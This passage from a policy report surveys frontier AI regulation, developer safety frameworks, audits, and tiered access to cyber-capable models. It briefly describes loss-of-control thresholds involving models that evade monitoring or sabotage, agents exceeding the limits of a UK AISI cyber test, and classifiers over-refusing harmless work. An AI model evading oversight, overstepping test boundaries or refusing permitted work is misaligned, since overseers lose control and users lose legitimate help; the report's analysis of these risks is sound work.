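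Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, which is the weak point of this approach. CSET sees the main protection as setting risk tiers in advance, because a company then can't quietly move them when a launch date approaches. It can still set them too high. Developers have less choice over their methods. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories will often need methods that are "at least the state of the art" unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk, so a test that was good enough in 2025 may fall short in 2027.

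Signatories record this work in two documents. The framework describes how the company handles systemic risk in general, and *AI Act Documents* reproduces the signatories' commitment to create, implement and update it. The model report explains why the risks of one particular model are acceptable, and the company sends it to the EU's AI Office before the model reaches the market. CSET criticises the code for requiring companies to publish only summaries, and only when a model could pose more risk than those already on the market.

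### Prevention duties elsewhere

Prevention duties apply before anything has gone wrong, unlike the duty to report an incident.

| Jurisdiction | What the developer must do | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Test the most advanced models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the weights | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, including those from internal use; publish a report with each new frontier model | 1 January 2026 |
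| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework much like California's | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Identify, assess and reduce the risks of the largest models throughout their life | 22 January 2026 |
| China, generative AI measures | Keep prohibited content out of public services; pass a security assessment and file the algorithm if the service can shape public opinion | 15 August 2023 |
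| United Kingdom | No equivalent law | – |

Illinois's SB 315 needs its own row in a developer's list, because a framework that satisfies California's law doesn't automatically satisfy another state's.

California mostly holds companies to their own promises. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Such a law gives companies a reason to promise little and to keep their commitments vague, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague commitment. Anthropic keeps its ambitious voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework it wrote for such laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework is weaker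 and contains no binding rules on internal deployment. Anthropic, however, says it separates the two to keep the voluntary policy focused on the gravest risks.

South Korea's duties resemble the EU's more than California's, but the government promised at least a year without fines. China's rules govern what a public service tells its users, so a model could pass the Chinese assessment without anybody checking whether it evades oversight. Research that never reaches the public falls outside the rules. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but developers take part voluntarily. No British law specifically requires a company to have a safety framework before it releases a frontier model.

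### What three developers promise

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all set a threshold for weapons and another for models that might escape oversight.

| Developer | Weapons threshold | Loss-of-control threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | People rely heavily on the model and give it wide access to sensitive assets, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
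| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | The model works like a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| Google | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control |

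The companies use different baselines to measure how much a model helps with weapons, although their thresholds look alike. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as its example of a baseline, but only for a higher threshold that concerns new kinds of weapon. A new model seems to add less when the baseline is later, so it could cross one company's threshold and stay under another's with identical test results.

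The loss-of-control thresholds differ more. OpenAI's describes an ability that the company can test for before anyone uses the model. Anthropic's depends partly on where the model is used, so the same weights could meet the threshold in an AI laboratory but not in a travel agency. Google's applies when the company cannot rule out a danger, so a model probably meets it earlier, since a lack of evidence counts against the model.

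Developers also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI won't deploy the model until safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Google periodically reassesses misalignment risk, including for high-risk internal uses, and if it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. Anthropic promises to report on the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring. It expects that it can show sabotage is unlikely, but won't guarantee it.

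Google and Anthropic both base some decisions on what other companies do. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may judge that its own release adds little risk. Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to reach acceptable risk whatever competitors do, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. This argument has some merit, but if every company reasons this way, each can cite the others, and safeguards can weaken across the industry.

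The frameworks also change faster than laws. Anthropic's went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists four versions of its framework since May 2024. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. With the right tools, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework that defines the level. Anyone who wants to know what a company promised when it released a model has to look up the version in force on that date.

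### One global standard or regional versions

CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate models for separate jurisdictions, because training one above the EU threshold costs so much. But a developer can make regional versions without a second training run by serving the same weights everywhere and varying the filters, features or identity checks by country. The continuing expense is testing, because a change to the model may affect each configuration differently. A developer with three configurations and four updates a year would run 12 rounds of tests instead of four.

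A single strict standard has drawbacks too. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Strict filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, blocks some harmless debugging. A hospital in a country with no AI law would face these drawbacks even though its parliament never required the safeguards, but it would also get protection that local law doesn't provide.

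For the gravest risks, developers should apply the same safeguards everywhere, because users can easily move between regions. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can route a connection through another country, buy an account there or go through a careless reseller. If a developer filters biological questions strictly in 30 countries and loosely in one, a determined attacker will use the loosely filtered one, and the resulting harm wouldn't stay there. Developers also can't count on knowing who their users are, as the Fable 5 order showed.

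It therefore makes sense for developers to apply the same minimum safeguards against CBRN weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of control worldwide, and to add local rules on top. Privacy notices, labels on AI-generated images and restrictions around elections can differ by country, because a user who evades them usually gains little and the harm is mostly local. Applying every country's rules worldwide would be worse, because a developer that enforced China's content rules everywhere would censor people in countries where the same speech is legal.

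A government may also demand weaker safeguards than the developer's minimum, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Regional settings don't solve that problem, and a developer that lowers its minimum for one powerful buyer will have trouble refusing the next.

Common international standards would make the choice easier. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI argued for shared definitions of good evidence and agreed baselines for safeguards. Anthropic also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Both companies would save money under a single standard and have a lot of influence over its content, so their proposals deserve scrutiny but shouldn't be dismissed for that reason.

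### Twelve frameworks against a benchmark

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, examined how much such frameworks commit companies to. They scored the 12 frameworks that developers had published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. For each of the 780 pairings of company and criterion, they gave a score, the quotations it was based on and their reasons.

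The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also scored an imaginary company that matched the best practice among the 12 companies on each of the 65 criteria. It scored 54%.

The gap was widest in governance, where combining the companies' best practices would earn 75% but the median company scored 20%. Governance practices should also be the easiest to copy, because other industries have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Safeguards against loss of control were often little more than research plans.

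Some company has been willing to make each of the promises behind the 54% figure, but the figure doesn't show that one company could keep them all at once. Even the imaginary firm falls far short of the benchmark, which may reflect the benchmark's design as much as the firms' commitments. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the study. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They also acknowledge that they assessed written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, so a company with good practices but a short document would score badly.

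The scores are also out of date for the leading developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI safety nonprofit METR, lists the same 12 companies with Anthropic's policy at version 2.2 and Google's at 3.0, and both companies have since replaced those versions. The finding about vague wording is less dated. Stelling and colleagues objected to phrases such as "as appropriate" at important decision points, and Google still leaves release decisions to "the appropriate governance function".

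### Who checks compliance

In the EU, the AI Office receives the model reports and can question them. The code requires independent outside evaluators to test a model, with exceptions, such as when the developer can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. In California, the attorney general can seek fines. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire an auditor, so the state depends heavily on what companies publish and employees disclose.

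Anthropic has promised to pay a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. Its policy also provides for outside reviewers to assess its reasoning. These reviewers have no financial interest in the company and may publish their criticism. Their review is compulsory only if Anthropic's trust requests it, or if a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Otherwise Anthropic describes it as a practice to work towards.

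An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can see models and records before the public does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. In October, Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, which found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation in November.

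That result matters for compliance because Anthropic's policy makes outside review compulsory under certain conditions, one of which is a doubling of the pace of progress plausibly caused by automated research. The two measurements may not match exactly, but an outsider has now produced a figure close to a threshold that Anthropic would otherwise have judged alone. According to thezvi, METR also questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. An evaluator willing to say both things in public is useful, but METR still depends on the access Anthropic grants, and Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement.

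On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The auditor could provide a check that SB 53 lacks, if it may publish its findings. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break no law unless it had also written the audit into the framework that California can enforce.

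## Deciding who may use which capabilities

Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, need help that a model should refuse to almost everyone else. A worldwide minimum of safeguards would block them in every country, so developers need a way to lift some safeguards for testers but not for criminals who make the same requests. Developers do this with access tiers, which are levels of access that depend on what the developer has verified about the user.

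The developer can start with cheap automatic checks on everyone and ask for personal documents only from people who want more.

| Check | Evidence | Who gets wrongly refused | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Internet address, country of the payment card | Travellers, people with foreign cards | Address, card and company papers point to different countries |
| Sanctions lists | Names, dates of birth, company numbers | People who share a name with a listed person | A listed person turns out to pay for the account |
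| Ownership | Company registers, shareholders' declarations | Firms whose foreign owner takes no part in their work | A shell company with no staff buys a lot of access |
| Identity | Government ID, selfie, business records | People whose documents the software misreads | Many strangers use one verified account, which suggests resale |
| Intended use | The applicant's plans and track record | Independent researchers, small charities | Requests don't match the plans |
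| Access tier | All of the above, plus the applicant's own security | Defenders who can't afford the required security | Restricted capabilities appear in an outsider's product |
| Deployment channel | Contracts, the reseller's customer records | Customers whose only reseller lacks approval | A refused customer reappears through another channel |

People who are wrongly refused access tend to complain, while people who are wrongly given it do not. A developer that judges its checks by complaints will therefore tend to think they are too strict.

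### Where the user is

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a list of countries they support. China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran are on none of them, but the lists disagree about several other countries. In June 2026, OpenAI's list for its API and Google's list for its Gemini API both included Ethiopia, which was missing in April from Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*

| Country | OpenAI (API) | Google (Gemini API) | Anthropic (Claude) |
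|---|---|---|---|
| China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran | No | No | No |
| Ethiopia, DR Congo, Sudan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | Yes | No |

All three companies are American and are subject to the same sanctions law, so the law alone can't explain these differences. The lists don't include reasons for leaving out particular countries. A hospital in Addis Ababa therefore can't tell whether Anthropic sees a legal obstacle or a security risk in Ethiopia, or just hasn't dealt with the country yet.

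Access also depends on the product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes territories such as Greenland and Bermuda that its API list omits. Google advises people outside its supported countries to try the Gemini API through Vertex AI, its cloud platform.

Location checks make mistakes because they rely on indirect evidence. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, customers may have trouble logging in while they travel, and the error can persist after they return home. OpenAI also blocks people who pay with a method from an unsupported country, which could block a student living in Paris who still uses her bank card from Hong Kong. In 2025, Google warned users of Colab, its service for running code on rented machines, that the region check used the machine's location, so a person in a supported country could fail it.

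People who hide their location often leave contradictions between their internet address, payment card and company papers. One contradiction is weak evidence, since a Brazilian consultant working from Lisbon for a month would produce the same pattern. It justifies asking for more evidence before closing the account.

### Who owns the company

The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bars customers from giving access to people, organisations or countries under US sanctions. Software can compare applicants' names with the sanctions lists, but many people share a name, and a Russian or Arabic name may have several spellings in Latin letters. A date of birth or company number is usually enough to tell whether the applicant is the one listed. A listed person may also own a company that isn't on the lists, so the developer has to find out who owns the applicant.

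On 4 September 2025, Anthropic extended its country restrictions to cover ownership. According to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company refuses to serve any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from a place where Anthropic's products are unavailable, regardless of where the organisation operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. The rule also covers customers who come through outside cloud providers, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

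Groups from restricted regions had kept using Anthropic's models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and Anthropic wanted to close that gap. It argues that the law in countries like China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that their staff can't easily refuse, wherever they work and whatever they want. Anthropic also worries that such companies could build applications for hostile militaries or train rival models on Claude's answers (distillation).

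The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the Financial Times thought ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be among the companies affected by the ban. An Anthropic executive put the cost of the ban in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). In Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

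One objection to the rule is that it excludes companies based on ownership, regardless of their conduct. A design studio in Singapore loses access if a Chinese furniture maker buys 51% of it, even if nobody at the studio does anything suspicious. Anthropic can reply that good conduct doesn't protect a company from a legal order to hand over data. That reply is reasonable, but American companies also face such orders under the CLOUD Act, so a cautious European customer could use the same argument against buying from Anthropic.

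The rule is also broader than the reasons for it. Anthropic justifies it by the danger from authoritarian adversaries, but the wording covers every region Anthropic doesn't support. If Claude's country list decides what counts as unsupported, an Ethiopian bank's subsidiary in Kenya would lose access along with a Chinese defence contractor's subsidiary. Anthropic may not have intended this, and could fix it with a separate, shorter list of countries for the ownership rule.

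Anthropic's motives are partly commercial and political as well. It says it doesn't want these companies to compete with trusted American and allied firms, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Dario Amodei had publicly argued for technology sanctions on China. The ban may do little to hold Chinese companies back. Free Malaysia Today reports that the absence of ChatGPT and other American products from China had encouraged the growth of Chinese models. Excluded companies can also run models with downloadable weights, so the ban probably does more to keep them from using Claude than to keep them from using capable AI.

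### Forty-four per cent or a majority

The words "directly or indirectly" hide a problem of arithmetic. Suppose a firm in an unsupported region owns 55% of a holding company, and the holding company owns 80% of the applicant. One way to calculate the firm's indirect stake is to multiply:

0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44

At 44%, the applicant is below the threshold and gets access.

The other way is to check for a majority at each step. With 55% of the votes, the firm can normally choose the holding company's directors. Those directors decide how to vote the holding company's whole 80% stake in the applicant. The firm can therefore control both companies, so the applicant doesn't get access.

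Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Multiplication gives the firm's share of the applicant's profits, so if both companies paid out all their profits, the firm would receive 44 cents of each dollar the applicant earned. Checking each step shows whether the firm can give the applicant orders. Anthropic mainly worries that a government could pressure the owner, which could then pressure its subsidiary, so the second calculation suits its purpose better.

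Multiplying ownership stakes can be stricter than checking for a majority at each step. Suppose the firm owns 45% of the applicant directly and 20% of a second company, which owns another 30% of the applicant. Multiplication adds 6% to the direct 45%, for a total of 51%, and the applicant fails. Checking each step counts only the direct 45%, because the firm doesn't hold a majority of the second company, and the applicant passes. A rule that doesn't specify the method can therefore produce opposite results for the same shareholders.

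The 50% test in Anthropic's announcement is only one example of a wider ban on companies controlled from unsupported regions, so Anthropic would probably refuse the applicant in the first case despite the 44%. The second case is harder to predict, because the 51% is over the threshold but the firm may not control anything. Anthropic's commercial terms don't settle it, because they contain no ownership percentage and refer customers to a separate policy on supported regions.

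The uncertainty mostly hurts the customer, who could lose access because of a calculation that the terms don't define. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that a customer is breaking the regional policy, and it accepts no liability for the losses. A customer who disagrees must first try to settle the dispute informally and can demand arbitration only after 45 days, possibly without the service for all that time.

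The US Treasury applies its 50% rule on sanctions at each step in a chain of ownership, without multiplying the percentages together. Anthropic could adopt that method by adding one sentence, though it would also have to decide how to treat joint ventures split exactly in half. The Treasury's threshold includes them, but Anthropic's is "more than 50%", so it covers them only if they meet the vaguer test of control.

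### Who is asking, and what for

The three companies differ in how much proof of identity they ask for. On its regional page for the Gemini API, Google mentions only that users must be 18 or older and may have to verify their age. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may check a business against official registration or tax records and screen it for risk. Individuals verifying their identity with OpenAI need an original government ID from a supported country and sometimes a selfie. In April 2025, Singh reported in Business Standard that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk for resale.

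Anthropic asks only some users for ID, "for a few use cases" that it hasn't specified, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. An outside company, Persona, collects and keeps these users' IDs and selfies. Anthropic's *Identity verification* says that Anthropic can look at the records when needed, such as for an appeal, but doesn't copy the images or train models on them.

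Honest people fail these checks too. In *Organization verification "Identity rejected" after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a developer who wanted to use GPT-5 says he completed the ID check, then saw the status "Identity rejected" and had no second attempt. Another applicant got stuck because of the language of his documents. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, he was told that support staff couldn't reset the check, although he could keep using the models that didn't require it. These are individual complaints and don't show how often the check fails. But blurry photos are an ordinary cause of failure, and Anthropic allows several attempts for that reason, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. This has little downside and seems the better policy.

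Trying again doesn't help someone whose passport is from an unsupported country. In *Organization Verification Policy*, another forum post, a user asked whether a Russian ID disqualifies its holder wherever they live. OpenAI requires an ID from a supported country, which suggests that it does. A Russian programmer who moved to Berlin to get away from her government might therefore fail verification because her passport is Russian.

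Even a successful identity check may not establish what an authority wants to know. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* lists driving licences among the documents that Anthropic accepts, and these often don't show citizenship. If Anthropic had checked every user's licence before the nationality order on Fable 5, it still might not have known whom to exclude. An ID also proves only who opened the account. The holder can give the account to someone else the next day, and the developer then has to detect the change from how the account is used.

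Intended use is harder to verify than identity, because a defender and a criminal looking for a flaw may send the same request. For its cybersecurity programme, OpenAI asks organisations about their security work, the tasks they plan and the workspace they will use. A bank with a security department can answer easily, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have equally good reasons and much less paperwork. AI developers should therefore accept other evidence, such as flaws the applicant has previously reported to the software's owners.

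### Opening cyber capabilities to a few

#### Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in early April 2026 by giving roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Within two months, these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On 2 June, the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

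Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access, though the announcement doesn't list them. Some partners received the less restricted Mythos 5 a week later, so their own security and Anthropic's choice of partners matter a great deal.

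#### Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers for people who do authorised security work. OpenAI described them as follows in November 2026:

| Access | Who gets it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models, including GPT-6 Astra, with all the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations that defend systems | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on Astra |
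| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, after stronger verification | Fewer refusals on Astra too, plus specialised models for penetration testing and writing exploits |

Admission to Red is the decision OpenAI most needs to get right, because the step from Blue to Red matters most for the riskiest work. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reports an internal test with advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue access. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI chose requests that test the limits, so Blue may still be useful for everyday work such as analysing malware or fixing flaws.

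OpenAI opened Astra even more gradually. It first gave the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, which it declined to name, according to Fortune (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI released the model itself to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and was due to give paying ChatGPT customers and API developers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that customers who had to wait were annoyed and that Sam Altman apologised.

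Even after approval, the reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects. Customers may use Daybreak only for internal work, on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell it or build it into a product. Individuals need a physical security key to sign in, so a stolen password isn't enough to take over an account. OpenAI also monitors customers' use and requires them to make legal declarations about it.

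These conditions mainly guard against untrustworthy people. A model that refuses fewer requests can also overstep its instructions while an honest defender is using it, and identity checks don't prevent that. OpenAI acknowledges this risk and advises customers to keep such agents away from the open internet and sensitive systems. It also encourages them to use a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen, but as of August 2026 it did not require it.

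### The defenders who wait longest

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into frequent refusals from the leading models in the summer of 2026. Those outside the tiers have to work with such refusals while they wait for access, and how long they wait depends partly on where they live. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of 14 countries in the June expansion of Glasswing, all friendly to the United States: India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and eight countries in Europe. The list includes no country in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

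New Zealand has only about five million people, so population alone doesn't explain the choice. But counting the people an attack could affect does favour large countries and companies that sell software worldwide. An attack on an electricity supplier in Ghana can't put 100 million people at risk, even if it would cut power to the whole country. Political risk can delay access further. On 30 June, Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations but was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

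Anthropic answers that it intends to expand the programme much further geographically and that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need such tools. It argues that general access requires safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knows, any other developer has built. In the meantime, it plans to admit more infrastructure providers and to offer Mythos-level help with specific defensive tasks through a separate verification programme. OpenAI likewise says it wants to reach "trusted defenders everywhere" before attackers can use such capabilities at scale.

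There is a good argument for starting with the makers of widely used software. If Anthropic's partners fix a flaw in an operating system, a hospital in Accra benefits as soon as it installs the update, without ever using Mythos. Such fixes don't protect software that a contractor wrote for one ministry, or old machines that nobody updates. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without adequate safeguards. If that forecast is right, defenders still waiting for access in 2027 may face attackers who already have such models.

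The developers' answer therefore justifies a staged release, but not the particular order. Anthropic could also consider the share of a country's people who depend on a system, which would put Ghana's electricity supplier near the front. It could admit national cyber defence teams too, since one team can examine software for many small organisations that would never meet the security requirements themselves.

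### The same customer through another channel

The last step is to check whether a customer can get around the developer's decision by going through another company. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, developers control how a model first becomes available but often share responsibility afterward with others, including cloud providers and model-hosting platforms. For example, a company that fails an ownership check for Anthropic's own API might apply to a cloud reseller, which may ask only for a credit card.

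Anthropic's terms forbid customers from reselling its services without approval and require them to cooperate when Anthropic wants to verify who they are and what they do. OpenAI also supplies Daybreak models through Amazon's cloud platform, so its decisions to approve or refuse customers have to carry over to Amazon's systems. A developer that releases downloadable weights can't rely on a later seller to screen users, so it has to decide before release whether it would accept anyone at all as a user.

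## Working with local partners

Local partners know things that an AI developer doesn't. A reseller has information about the customers it screens, a lawyer in Dublin knows how to respond to letters from the EU, and a fraud investigator in Lagos may recognise a scam that staff in San Francisco would miss. But partners are also accountable to people other than the developer, and this can matter more than their skill when something goes wrong.

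| Partner | What it can see | What it can change | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal representative | Technical documents, letters from authorities | Nothing in the model, though it can resign | The developer and the authority |
| Cloud reseller | Its customers' records and, depending on the contract, their requests | Customers' access on its platform | Its owners, its customers, local courts |
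| Government customer | Its own use of the model, sometimes on classified systems | How its staff use the model, and sometimes the law | Ministers, parliament, courts |
| Safety institute | Unreleased models, often with some safeguards off | Its own test environment | Its government |
| Outside testing firm | Much the same as a safety institute | Its own test environment | The developers that pay it, often several at once |
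| Local expert | The answers the developer shows them | Test questions and advice | The developer, or an employer such as a university |

One organisation can appear in several rows. Amazon resells Anthropic's models, and its researchers also found the Fable 5 bypass that Amazon took to the US administration. A contract could require a reseller to tell the developer about a dangerous flaw no later than it tells a government. It shouldn't forbid the reseller from approaching the government, because the developer could then conceal a real problem.

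### Representatives that the law requires

A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. Under Article 54 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the representative checks that the developer has written the technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation available to the authorities for 10 years after the model reaches the market. The AI Office may write to the representative instead of the developer, and the representative must supply evidence of compliance. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

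If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must also end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. A subsidiary would know the company well but would be unlikely to report its own parent. An outside law firm could resign more easily, but it would know mostly what the developer tells it. The Act requires the developer to enable the representative to do its job, so the written mandate should list the test results and incident reports that the firm is entitled to demand.

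South Korea has a similar duty in Article 36 of its AI Basic Act. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes it as applying to foreign companies without an address or office in Korea that reach one of three thresholds:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
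- an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year

The Korean representative reports to the science ministry on the most powerful systems, handles requests to confirm whether a system counts as "high-impact", and keeps in regular contact with officials. In spring 2026, only Anthropic had registered a representative, according to Son, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday. It named its Korean company, with a legal executive at headquarters as the responsible person, so officials in Seoul with an urgent question might still have to wait for working hours in California. The ministry said OpenAI must register a representative too, although OpenAI has a Korean company and the American guide describes the duty as applying to firms with no Korean office.

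The fine for not naming a representative is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), according to the legal publisher Chambers. An official told Son that companies worry less about the fine than about how the representative's authority might affect their contracts and their position under international law. South Korea's privacy law also required OpenAI to name its Korean company as its representative for personal data by 2 April 2026, so a developer may have to name a representative under two laws in the same country.

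### Safety institutes and dependence on one government

Safety institutes test models for dangerous abilities, often before release. They may switch off the safety classifiers to measure what the model itself can do, then test separately whether the safeguards would stop a user from using those abilities. The developer gets the findings and normally still decides whether to release the model.

Anthropic had worked with US government testers for nearly two years when the export order on Fable 5 arrived. On the day the government lifted the order, Anthropic promised to do more. It will give designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its technical staff will work alongside the evaluators. When Anthropic identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate,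 notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing. It will also show the government its threat reports before publication and provide computing power for testing and research. The commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic promises to act "quickly" without specifying a time limit.

Developers work with government testers mainly to gain expertise. Intelligence services may know which groups are trying to build a weapon, which a company can't learn by testing its model. A favourable verdict from government testers also carries more weight than the developer's own. But these testers work for the US government, which took Fable 5 offline and refused Britain an exemption. Anthropic reports the model's flaws to that government first, which also gives officials the earliest grounds for another order. Hiding the flaws would probably be worse, since officials already complained in June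 that the company had not taken the bypass seriously.

A second country's institute can reduce this dependence a little. If British and American testers agree that a flaw is minor, neither government can easily exaggerate it. But a British finding can't lift an American order, and every tester is another place where an unreleased model could leak or cause harm. In late July 2026, models from two developers exceeded the limits of a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI (2026) reports 19 such events, two of them involving its own model. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access but had not explicitly told the agents how they could use it.

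AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It resumed most of the work around the start of October. It is probably better to run the most dangerous tests at a few well-secured institutes than at many.

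### Data and computing inside the country

Governments that worry about depending on a foreign developer often ask for local storage or local computing, but neither gives them control of the model's weights. Local storage keeps users' conversations and files on disks in the country, although the model may run elsewhere. Local computing also puts the chips that run the model in the country.

OpenAI for Countries is OpenAI's programme for working with local partners. In December 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the data-centre company NEXTDC to plan, build and operate a large AI campus in Eastern Creek, Sydney (OpenAI, 2025). If built, the campus would handle sensitive work for government, business and research, and OpenAI intends to be one of its first customers.

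OpenAI says in a statement on security for the programme that nobody gets access to its models or information systems without its direct approval, and that it continuously oversees everyone who has access. It evaluates the risks of each new model before deployment and warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain sites. OpenAI also consults US officials, including those responsible for export controls, about these partnerships. Partner countries commit to invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States.

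The restrictions on access protect the weights but limit how much independence a partner country can gain from running a model locally. The Fable 5 order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so running that model in Sydney wouldn't have kept it available to Australians. Local computing helps more with other problems, such as a damaged undersea cable or a law requiring health records to stay in the country. A government that wants a service no foreign authority can switch off would need a fallback model with downloadable weights.

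### Testing in local languages

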